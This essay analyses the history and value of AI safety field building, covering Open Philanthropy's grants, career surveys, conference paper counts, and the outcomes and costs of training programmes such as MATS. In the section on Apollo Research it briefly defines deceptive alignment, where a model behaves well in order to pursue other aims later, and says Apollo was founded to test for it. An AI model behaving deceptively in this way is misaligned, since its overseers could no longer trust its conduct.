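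Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million of the $7 million because its staff had read the applications and thought good ones would otherwise be rejected. They believed the competition was very unlikely to have funded the extra projects without this grant, though some would have found money elsewhere. They also worried that talented academics who were turned down might give up on the subject, since this was the first competition aimed at mainstream academic research on AI safety.

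In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, announced that Open Philanthropy, which he ran, would make AI risk a major priority that year. It soon became the field's main funder, and had given $330 million by 2023. These are some of its early grants:

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI's research competition | 2015 | $1.2 million |
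| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.6 million over five years |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| MIRI | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |
| Forty PhD students | 2018–2022 | $8.7 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, renewal | January 2021 | $12 million over five years |

The Berkeley centre is a fairly clear case of money creating something new. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks and already had some research funding. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* explains that he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and that the foundation knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. The foundation estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good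 reputation. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal at more than twice the original sum. But the same funder made both decisions, so the renewal is weak evidence of success.

The PhD fellowships let students choose their topics. Open Philanthropy picked the first seven fellows in 2018 from more than 180 applicants. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) list eight and ten more. It accepted only four of 397 applicants in 2021, and eleven in 2022. A lack of applicants clearly didn't limit the programme. Several fellows were already doing well without it. Noam Brown, one of the first seven, had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, and later worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

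Training for larger numbers of people began only around 2021, with BlueDot's courses, Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamps, the pilot of MATS, and several workshops that brought students to California to meet researchers. Most of the money therefore came when AI safety was already fifteen or twenty years old but still early in its growth, since only a few dozen people worked in it full time in 2017.

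### What people said had influenced their careers

In 2023 Asya Bergal's team at Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising students. Each person named the four influences they thought had been most important in leading them to their present career, without choosing from a list. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

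| Influence | People who named it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Bergal cautions that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building, and that knowing who was asking may have led people to think of programmes the team funded. She also cautions that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

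The survey also included only people who had stayed in this kind of work or seemed likely to enter it, so it cannot show how many students attended a university group and then did something else. The 60% figure measures how many people these organisations reached, not what Open Philanthropy's money added. 80,000 Hours, for example, had been giving career advice for years before the period the survey mostly covers, and might have reached many of the same people on a smaller budget.

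A top-four influence can also mean very different things. Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants, guessed her friends at Oxford got her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought students in Harvard's safety group made him much more likely to attend a Redwood bootcamp by repeatedly reminding him to apply for things. If a career lasts 40 years, bringing someone in six months early adds about an eightieth as much as bringing in someone who would never have come. Bergal chose these two people, along with others who credited their programmes, so their accounts don't show which kind of effect is more common.

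Even so, only a large bias could explain the whole result. If half of the people who named a funded programme did so only because of who was asking, the figure would still be 30%. The survey is good evidence that programmes influenced people's choice of career, but weaker evidence about how much extra work resulted.

It is weaker evidence on whether early investment did better than later investment. Yudkowsky wrote many of his best-known essays before 2010, and six times as many people named his writing as named MATS. But MATS had existed for only about two years and had trained few people, whereas anyone could read the essays online. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Toby Ord, William MacAskill, Peter Singer and the blogger Scott Alexander received a combined 101 mentions for their writing, more than university groups did. Books and blogs cost little compared with most field building, and some of these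 authors would have written them without support from anyone in AI safety.

### From a grant to Apollo Research

In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, paid Marius Hobbhahn to do some safety research alongside his PhD in machine learning. He had been preparing for AI safety work for seven years, and had worried about his finances and about losing a stable career. The grant largely removed those worries. He was also encouraged that someone else thought he was good enough to bet on.

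Hobbhahn then paused his PhD and joined MATS in early 2023, where Evan Hubinger mentored him and he had time to run experiments and work out a research agenda. He came to think that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it has worked out that this will help it achieve other aims later, and that nobody was building tests for it. He met some of Apollo's first staff through MATS, people in the San Francisco Bay Area urged him to start the organisation, and AI safety donors provided the initial funding. Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

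There is no strong reason to doubt him, but he can't know whether someone else would have started a similar organisation. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded two years earlier, already had people testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and they might have gone on to test for deception too.

Funders can also easily count Apollo several times. If Hobbhahn needed the grant, MATS and the starting capital to found it, each funder can truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without its money, but adding up their claims would count Apollo three times. A funder who compares field building with direct work should divide the credit, or judge all three together against their combined cost.

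That cost includes what made MATS possible. Its co-leader Ryan Kidd came to the field through an effective altruism group in Queensland and *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. A workshop then brought him from Australia to Berkeley, where he met funders and researchers. He says the workshop gave him the confidence to expand MATS.

Apollo started about eight years after Hobbhahn first read about AI safety, but only about one year after the grant. The grant worked quickly because Hobbhahn had already trained himself. A funder with a short deadline could look for other people who have nearly finished preparing, but it will find them only if someone interested them in the subject years earlier.

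### Whether the early agendas lasted

If early funding set the direction of AI safety, the topics it supported before 2020 should make up much of the research now. Three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a count that used a language model to sort papers into 17 topics by title and abstract. About nine tenths date from 2024 or later.

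| Topic with early support | Who supported it | Closest present topic | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining AI decisions | FLI, 2015 | Interpretability | 657 (28%) |
| Learning what people value | FLI, 2015; Berkeley centre, 2016 | Alignment training | 457 (20%) |
| Coping with unfamiliar situations | FLI, 2015 | Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) |
| Theory of ideal reasoners | MIRI, with a 2017 grant | Agent foundations | 27 (1%) |
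| Forecasting | FLI, 2015 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 (0.3%) |

The matches are loose. A study of how a robot should explain itself to a person is quite different from tracing calculations inside a language model, although both might help people understand a machine. The counts also understate agent foundations and forecasting, which people often publish on forums or as reports. Some topics that safety organisations take very seriously hardly appear at these conferences, such as control, which has nine papers.

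The best case for early investment having a lasting influence is in alignment training. In 2015, Christiano led an FLI-funded project on learning human values. Two years later, he and his colleagues published a method of learning from human comparisons, and much of today's alignment training descends from it. But Christiano was already working on alignment before the grant, and OpenAI employed him when he did the 2017 research, so the grant may have made little difference.

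The case that early investment shaped research is weaker for interpretability and robustness, because machine learning researchers had their own reasons to study both. Engineers wanted to know why models made mistakes, and by 2014 it was a well-known puzzle that small changes to a picture could fool an image classifier. Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

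In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would matter, and it welcomed the variety of the proposals. It noticed that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was somewhat under-represented among the winning proposals. It also suspected that some strong applicants had withdrawn because the grants were small for the paperwork they required. Nearly all leading AI systems now use deep learning. The funders had identified several questions that people still ask, but they had supported less work on the technology that made those questions urgent.

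AI safety research developed less smoothly than some histories suggest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces a direct line from Bostrom and Yudkowsky through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to alignment, control and interpretability. *Concrete Problems*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Christiano and others, set out five practical problems. Two of them, how to stop an AI system from causing unwanted side effects and how to let it explore safely while it learns, do not have their own topics among the 17 topics. Another, scalable oversight, which concerns how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they struggle to judge, has one, with 164 papers.

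The field has changed direction at least once. Campos and Schiff describe a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and its allies to people connected with effective altruism, especially Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano. The newcomers thought AI would improve gradually and that making it safe was easier than MIRI believed, so they favoured experiments on existing systems and close ties with AI companies. Grants reflected this change. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million (Open Philanthropy, 2017), eight times its general support grant to MIRI that year (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

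A richer funder moved the field towards other methods despite MIRI's fifteen-year head start. Many of the founders' terms stayed in use, including "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it). Researchers had good reason to keep words that others already understood, even if they disagreed with the people who chose them.

### A shared culture

Sociological work describes habits that paper counts miss. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and have merged several groups into a community with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They illustrate this with an imagined student who joins a university group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*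 and takes a job at an AI company, then spends her evenings reading papers on the community's forums.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to argue that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon may lead people to think too much alike. It proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to check their claims.

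Eric Drexler argues that AI safety researchers came to assume in this way that any sufficiently capable AI would resemble an animal, with a single point of view and a drive to survive. He thinks this treats one possibility as inevitable, because animals got those traits from evolution, which AI systems did not go through. If he is right, the field's first members made a mistake that lasted. But researchers could also hold this view because they find the arguments convincing, or because companies are now building AI agents that pursue goals over long periods.

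Critics disagree about how much the field has changed. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that started with a narrow technical view of alignment, drew criticism for excluding outsiders, and has since expanded to include technical AI governance and the safety of whole systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) still calls it insular. It also argues that the field's way of calculating catastrophic harms shaped AI companies' published safety frameworks, and that the companies designed these frameworks without consulting the public. *Mind the Gap* supports part of this criticism with a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, which found that safety researchers and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own groups.

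These studies suggest that the founders' concern with catastrophe has lasted better than their methods. The studies can't show that early money is the reason, because people who worry about catastrophe would probably join a field devoted to preventing it, no matter who had paid for its first workshops.

### Growth after ChatGPT

The conference papers also show how much of the field's growth came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

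| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Authors submit papers several months before each conference, so 2024 was the first year when most could have started their work after ChatGPT appeared. The conferences also grew, but if safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2023 level, they would have accepted about 136 safety papers in 2024 instead of 370.

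After ChatGPT's release, companies had new products to make safe, researchers could experiment on much better models, and AI safety was suddenly in the news. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the first people to take courses at BlueDot and MATS would also have been publishing by 2024, so the timing of the increase in research doesn't by itself show how much was due to them and how much to ChatGPT.

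In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder, either through an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Even if early investment deserves credit for every linked paper in 2026, more than four fifths of the 954 had no known link.

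Some of those people may still have benefited from earlier safety work. They can use its methods and datasets without acknowledging a safety funder, and reviewers who know the subject may be more willing to accept their papers. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, or about 5%. This is a rough lower limit on its influence, and nobody has a good estimate of the upper limit.

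The conference counts also miss much of the early field's output, because safety researchers in 2019 often posted their work on forums or presented it at workshops. The rise from nine papers to 999 partly reflects work moving into the conferences, so it exaggerates how much the field grew.

Outside events probably caused most of the increase in conference papers, while earlier investment meant that trained people were available when demand rose. Campos and Schiff report that politicians, journalists and newcomers all wanted the attention of a small number of experts in 2023. Foundation-funded doctors and philosophers had been in a similar position when Congress wanted advice on bioethics. An extra expert in 2023 could have advised a government that was only starting to form its views. To have one ready, a funder would have had to start years before anyone knew ChatGPT was coming.

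### Whether field builders helped start the race

The people who paid for early AI safety work also helped found three of the companies that now lead AI development. Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Musk helped found OpenAI the same year he paid for FLI's competition, and he, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged it $1 billion. Christiano and Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy assess the FLI proposals, attended OpenAI's founding dinner, and each later led its safety team. Amodei then left and founded Anthropic with several colleagues.

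Because of these links, a commenter in the discussion of Bergal's post objected that capacity building has probably done more harm than good so far, but was unsure whether the companies should count. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, replied that anyone who defines the harms that broadly must define the benefits just as broadly. He wrote that because of the same movement, there are people with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and others now turn to them for advice. He thought this might outweigh the damage from faster AI progress.

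Bergal agreed, and added that she doubts the movement sped up AI much. She thinks that without the movement, the world would face the same dangers with less understanding of them and less time to prepare usefully. She also expects field building to affect the speed of AI less from now on, because so much other money and talent is already going into AI.

Habryka called it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect has been strongly negative. He thinks that some kinds of capacity building are predictably very good and others predictably very bad, and that the bad ones undermine what the good ones achieve. His rough test is whether a programme puts people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately, rather than where they are rewarded for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves. His organisation closed one of its main programmes in 2023, partly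 out of fear that it was helping to speed up AI.

The dispute depends on how much later powerful AI would have come without these companies, and how well people would have used the extra time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety movement lowered the chance of catastrophe by four percentage points, but raised it by one point for each year it sped AI up. The movement would then have done net harm only if it sped AI up by more than four years. If nobody had been worrying about AI, though, people would have made less use of an extra year. If each year of speedup therefore raised the chance by only half a point, the threshold would be eight years.

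Critics therefore need to believe either that the companies sped up AI development by many years, or that other people would have started preparing for AI without the movement. Bergal needs to believe that rivals would have built similar systems nearly as soon. The history of language models is consistent with both views. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind OpenAI's first GPT model, because training a language model then took only a handful of graphics chips. This may mean that someone else would soon have made it. But many universities had the chips, and OpenAI still made the breakthrough first, in 2018.

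Habryka argues for counting costs and benefits equally broadly. This defends the movement as a whole, but a donor can usually support one part without another. Yudkowsky could have written his essays without introducing anyone to Thiel. If that introduction sped up AI, it was a bad investment, however much good the essays did.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the most discussed example. It gave Karnofsky a board seat, and the foundation hoped he would influence the company's approach to safety. Campos and Schiff summarise the criticism that the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated AI, and the reply that OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere. The grant was worth 3% of what OpenAI's founders had pledged, which supports the reply. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* adds that Altman had invited the foundation to join and did not seem to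 need its money. The commenter also said it was a mistake to think the grant had brought OpenAI into existence, and admitted that it is hard to tell what difference Karnofsky made on the board.

Donors should apply this reasoning to their successes as well. If OpenAI could easily have replaced a $30 million grant, Open Philanthropy should also ask which of the researchers it supported would have found other funding. Berkeley's centre seems to have depended more on Open Philanthropy's support than the fellowship recipients did, since students like Brown had plenty of other options.

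### Ord's advice, twelve years on

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth, self-improvement and setting directions, and doing more of the research on specific risks in later decades. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts to feature on the Effective Altruism Forum, brought the essay back and asked readers whether the movement should have put more into community growth and less into research over the past decade.

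Only three people left comments. Mjreard leaned towards yes, because the movement still lacks the talent and power that large problems demand and has several times pulled people and money from programmes that were growing well. He was reluctant to be very confident because the past decade had also been a marked success. Ulf Graf thought more growth might have been worthwhile and suggested working with the School for Moral Ambition, which has persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer rested largely on her belief that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Tremlett had asked about effective altruism in general, so even a large vote would not have settled the question for AI safety.

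The history of AI safety gives Ord some support. A student who entered the field in 2016 could now have ten years' experience, and the field lacks experienced people most. Open Philanthropy turned away hundreds of applicants for its PhD fellowships between 2018 and 2021, and at least some of them would probably have made good mentors by now.

An early reader of Ord's essay objected in 2014 that a movement needs something to gather around. The reader argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talking about research attracts people who like to talk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good example of such research, which Campos and Schiff credit with bringing AI safety into mainstream academia. Ord had allowed for the objection by recommending some early research to help the movement grow.

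Another reader had pointed out that AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and that research done soon would make up a larger share of all the work completed beforehand if AI arrived early. Forecasts have since moved earlier, which makes this objection stronger than it was in 2014. Anyone who had followed Ord's schedule strictly would have left most specific research until after 2024, and might have skipped the 2017 work on learning from human preferences.

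## Whether building capacity stays worthwhile at every stage

Ord's plan began with field building and moved towards research as the danger came closer. Some funders now make a stronger claim, that at every stage of a field, however late, some people and some money would do more good in field building than in direct work.

This version of the claim is true if even one person runs excellent workshops and writes poor papers, so it could hold even if the return on field building has fallen a long way since 2014. It also doesn't specify how many people should switch. Asya Bergal gives a much stronger answer for 2026.

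### Bergal's case

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal argues that many of the people whom large safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation, or by joining one early enough to set its strategy. Her examples of these employers include Apollo, Redwood, the think tank RAND, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. The argument applies to marginal hires, the people an employer would take on next, and does not suggest that the employer's best researchers should leave.

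Most of Bergal's evidence is about whether capacity building works at all. She uses her team's 2023 survey and the career histories of nine people to answer the doubt that careers depend too much on chance for anyone to change them deliberately. In her experience, programmes and events can change careers even when they are not exceptionally well run. Writing and video are riskier, because a few pieces reach a huge audience and most reach hardly anyone.

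Her comparison with direct work is much weaker because, as she admits, it rests on her intuitions and those of people she trusts rather than on a rigorous method. Her job is to fund capacity building, so she can see its results better than almost anyone else, but she also has a reason to judge them favorably.

The people she quotes in support were not working on capacity building themselves, and they agree with different claims. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, would move "a decent number" of researchers and policy staff into it. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the field does too little of it, but he mainly wants researchers to do more alongside their research, which is a smaller change than leaving research. Buck Shlegeris did not know how many of the marginal hires could found or lead a capacity-building organisation, but thought that those who could should strongly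 consider it. He also said that any rule of thumb against joining MATS in its early days had turned out badly wrong. His own organisation, Redwood, has hired people who trained at MATS.

If field building is so much more valuable than research at the margin, there should be a reason people have not already moved into it. One commenter on Bergal's post said able people fear that field building is not a real career and that they could not return to research if their project failed. The commenter proposed that a funder insure them by promising $2,000 to $5,000 a month for five years to people who try, fail and cannot find another decent job. The commenter expected most to find one within months, so the promise would cost little. An obstacle like this could keep the return on field building above the return on research for years. Without one, people should keep moving into field building until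 an additional field builder and an additional researcher add about the same value.

### What the programmes have measured

There is little public evidence on recent returns. Laura Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes.

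Two evaluations estimate how many people a programme added to the field. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people to whom it offered places that year. When BlueDot accepted them, 18 were working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 were doing so roughly full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot thinks most of them would be doing other work without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The number of people the course added could be lower than 20, because ChatGPT came out during those two years and might have drawn some of the 20 in anyway. It could also be higher, because the course may have stopped some of the 85 from giving up.

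AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams under a mentor. In Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin tracked 101 participants from three camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them later published on AI or AI safety for the first time. Eight of those 21 had no earlier research experience in related fields, and the camp had plausibly changed their careers. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each additional researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000.

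The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and one of the alumni who called the camp pivotal co-founded Arb. The assessment's survey gives a much wider range than 5 to 10%. Four of 24 respondents, or 17%, said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The figure falls to 1.6% if none of the people who didn't respond would have said so.

ARENA, a five-week course in London, teaches the machine learning skills that safety research requires. ARENA reports that 26 people finished its May and June 2026 course. Six of them had full-time safety jobs lined up, all secured before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two as a direct result of attending. Participants estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material alone, so the course saved them about 4.6 weeks each, or a little over two years of work in total. One participant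 said the main benefit was structure and motivation, without which they might not have studied the material at all.

| Programme | What happened afterwards | Credited to the programme | Cost per additional researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 105 of 342 moved into AI safety | About 20 | About £7,500 |
| AI Safety Camp, three camps | 21 of 101 published for the first time | About 8 | $12,000–30,000 |
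| ARENA, summer 2026 | 6 of 26 had jobs | None of the 6 | No estimate |
| MATS | About 80% of alumni work in safety or security | No estimate | No estimate |

Two evaluations distinguish between participants who entered the field and those who entered because of the programme, and in both, the first group is several times larger than the second. Placement rates alone can therefore greatly overstate a programme's effect. BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could not find a definition of the term or an explanation of how BlueDot calculated the figure.

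MATS has trained 446 fellows, and about 10% of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or company. Its 80% placement rate looks typical of AI safety fellowships. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and roughly estimated that 80% still worked in the field. He found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he judged informally whether their jobs counted as AI safety work. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which suggests that one fellowship often isn't enough to get a job.

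Many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field without it. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni told MATS they would have taken part without a stipend. Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a survey from about two years earlier, in which 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months and another 14% said by one to six months. In the same survey, 63% had met a research collaborator at MATS.

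These figures show no clear trend across cohorts. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 64% to 100% of respondents from the fourth to seventh cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 33% to 40% from the eighth. But the latest groups had had less time to publish, and some groups had only a handful of respondents. Eight participants in ARENA's fifth course had job offers when it ended, as did six in its eighth. On the seventh course, 24 of the 29 participants were still applying for jobs or planning to.

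Competition for places has increased. Applications to ARENA rose from about 370 for the course that began in January 2026 to 571 for the one in May. A programme with more applicants can choose stronger people, which alone may raise its placement rate. Of ARENA's 26 most recent participants, twelve had PhDs or were studying for them, and eight already had some experience in AI safety. Such people learn quickly, but they are also the most likely to have succeeded without the course.

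### How to find out what a programme adds

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have entered it otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If each condition held half the time and the two were independent, only a quarter of placements would enlarge the field. Self-reports give some idea of how often the first condition holds, but hardly anyone has asked employers about the second.

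She proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Programmes already have applicants' scores, and anyone can look up who works in AI safety eighteen months later. The comparison is fair because selectors can barely distinguish people near the cutoff. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers for promise and later rated them again. Their scores typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two who turned out strongest had initially scored below average.

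MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. Roughly 600 on its largest track reached the final stage, and MATS made about 120 offers, so one round produced hundreds of near misses. Each mentor ranks their own applicants, so a study would have to compare people just above and below each mentor's cut-off. Smaller programmes would need to pool their data.

A comparison of applicants near the cut-off still cannot measure a programme's effect on its strongest participants. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said its courses exist mostly for the best three people in a group of fifteen, who may achieve more than the other twelve together. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

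Another commenter suggested that MATS choose one cohort by lottery from its strongest applicants. Kidd objected that the best mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that results would take 6 to 18 months to appear when the field may have only a few years. These are fair objections to a lottery, but someone could analyse records from past rounds now without changing who gets a place. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results, so the main funder may have evidence that no one else can check.

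### Recruits who join capabilities teams

Some people use their training to make AI more powerful, though estimates of how many vary with the definition. In the older MATS survey, 1.4% of respondents worked on capabilities, compared with 78% who had alignment jobs or did independent alignment research. Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, or about one for every 18 in AI safety. In MATS's more recent career data, one alumnus has a capabilities role for every eight in safety. The share may have risen since the older survey, but people who left for capabilities work may also have been less likely to answer it.

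A programme that produces eight safety recruits for every capabilities recruit breaks even if each capabilities recruit does eight times as much harm as each safety recruit does good. MATS staff think the harm is far smaller. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, they guessed that one additional typical safety scholar would offset the harm from five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. A member of the MATS team has since raised the guess to nearer 100, but said that ten "isn't crazy".

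Another commenter supported this with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, because the safety group grows by 50% and the capabilities group by 5%. This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. If the extra capabilities researchers make dangerous AI arrive sooner, all safety researchers have less time to do their work, including the original 1,000.

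A more basic disagreement is about which jobs count as safety work. One critic argued that much alignment research makes present models reliable enough to deploy but does not solve the problem of controlling far more capable ones. On that view, some of the eight safety recruits should be counted with the one in capabilities. If five of the eight each did as much harm as each of the other three did good, the programme would do net harm even if no alumni joined capabilities teams. Counting job titles cannot settle this, because people who disagree about the research will classify the same job differently.

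MATS also pointed out that most of its scholars already worked in machine learning or were studying a technical subject, and would probably have ended up in AI anyway. The program is therefore less responsible for those who go into capabilities, and those who choose safety are more valuable because some of them would otherwise have worked on capabilities.

### How many useful years a trainee has

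Whether training pays at a late stage depends heavily on how long a recruit's work will matter. Suppose there is a constant hazard h that human contributions stop mattering. At h = 0.25 a year, the chance of this happening in any one year is 22%, and there is an even chance that it happens within 2.8 years. Someone who starts work after T years of training can then expect

useful years = e^(−hT) / h

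A six-month programme yields about 3.5 useful years per trainee, and a four-year one about 1.5. The trainer gives up some direct work in the meantime. A full-time trainer who would otherwise do equally valuable research forgoes 0.47 expected useful years during the six-month programme and 2.5 during the four-year one. Dividing the work forgone by the work gained gives the number of additional recruits needed to break even:

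recruits needed = e^(hT) − 1

This counts only people who would not have joined otherwise, and assumes each is as productive as the trainer.

| Yearly hazard | Useful years after six months' training | Useful years after four years' training | Recruits needed, six months | Recruits needed, four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09 | 10.6 | 7.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 1.7 |
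| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 54 |

The lowest hazard roughly matches Kidd's forecast in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He took 2033 as a reasonable median date for human-level AI and gave a 20% chance that it would arrive by 2028. Human work might still matter after human-level AI arrives, or the most important decisions might come before then.

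At a hazard of 0.25, a six-month trainer needs about a one in eight chance of producing one additional researcher of equal ability. Under the multiplier argument, with forty-year careers, a year of recruiting needed only a one in 40 chance. A short deadline raises the threshold, but a trainer with ten students can still meet it. If 6% of the students join because of the course, the trainer adds 0.6 recruits, more than four times the number needed. The advantage disappears if the recruits are less than about a fifth as productive as the trainer.

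BlueDot's course has an even higher return on the time invested. Administering it took about four months of staff time. If a course today added 20 people to the field who each took two years to start work, they would contribute about 49 expected useful years at the same hazard. Volunteers and staff also spent time leading discussions, but probably far less than 49 years in total.

Training a PhD student takes only part of a supervisor's research time over four years. If it takes a tenth, the number needed falls from 1.7 to 0.17 per student, and students also produce research before they graduate. So a doctorate can still pass the test at this hazard, provided the student works on useful problems from the beginning. A degree that consists mostly of courses is much harder to justify.

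When time is short, bringing someone into the field sooner is worth more relative to recruiting someone who would never have joined. Suppose the six-month programme only lets a person join six months sooner. At a hazard of 0.25, that adds 0.4 useful years, or about 12% of what a person who would never have joined adds. At a hazard of 0.09, the share is about 4%. MATS's emphasis on speed therefore makes more sense on short timelines, although a full-time trainer must then speed up at least 1.1 people to break even.

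Recruits also give up the work they would otherwise have done. One commenter on Bergal's post had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressed to move into AI safety whatever their skills, and asked why someone with long experience in public health should do so. A field builder replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk, but agreed that moving does not make sense for everyone. If a recruit's old work was half as valuable as their new work, and both would stop mattering at the same time, the six-month trainer needs 0.31 recruits instead of 0.13.

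### Who pays the recruit's salary

Whether training new researchers is a good use of a funder's money depends partly on who pays their salaries. AI Safety Camp's cost per additional researcher is $12,000 to $30,000, and Arb Research estimates that supporting a researcher costs a charitable fund $80,000 a year. If the same funder pays for both, 3.5 years of a recruit's work cost $280,000 in salary plus up to $30,000 for training, or up to almost $89,000 a year. Paying an existing researcher $80,000 is then a better use of the money, unless the recruit is better than the next unfunded researcher. If a company, university or government pays the salary, the funder pays less than $9,000 for each year of research.

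Training is thus most attractive when people are scarcer than money or when someone else will employ the graduates. Experienced people are scarcer than money in 2026, and the expected donations may make this true of others too. Junior researchers are much less scarce, because fellowships train more of them than the field can employ.

### How soon recruits become useful

In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone asked whether short timelines favoured direct work, and a participant replied that recruits often become useful within a year. That participant conceded that short timelines count somewhat against working with school pupils, though another participant had seen pupils become useful within a year too. Shlegeris had a similar impression, telling Bergal that each year goes somewhat better because of capacity building from that year or the one before.

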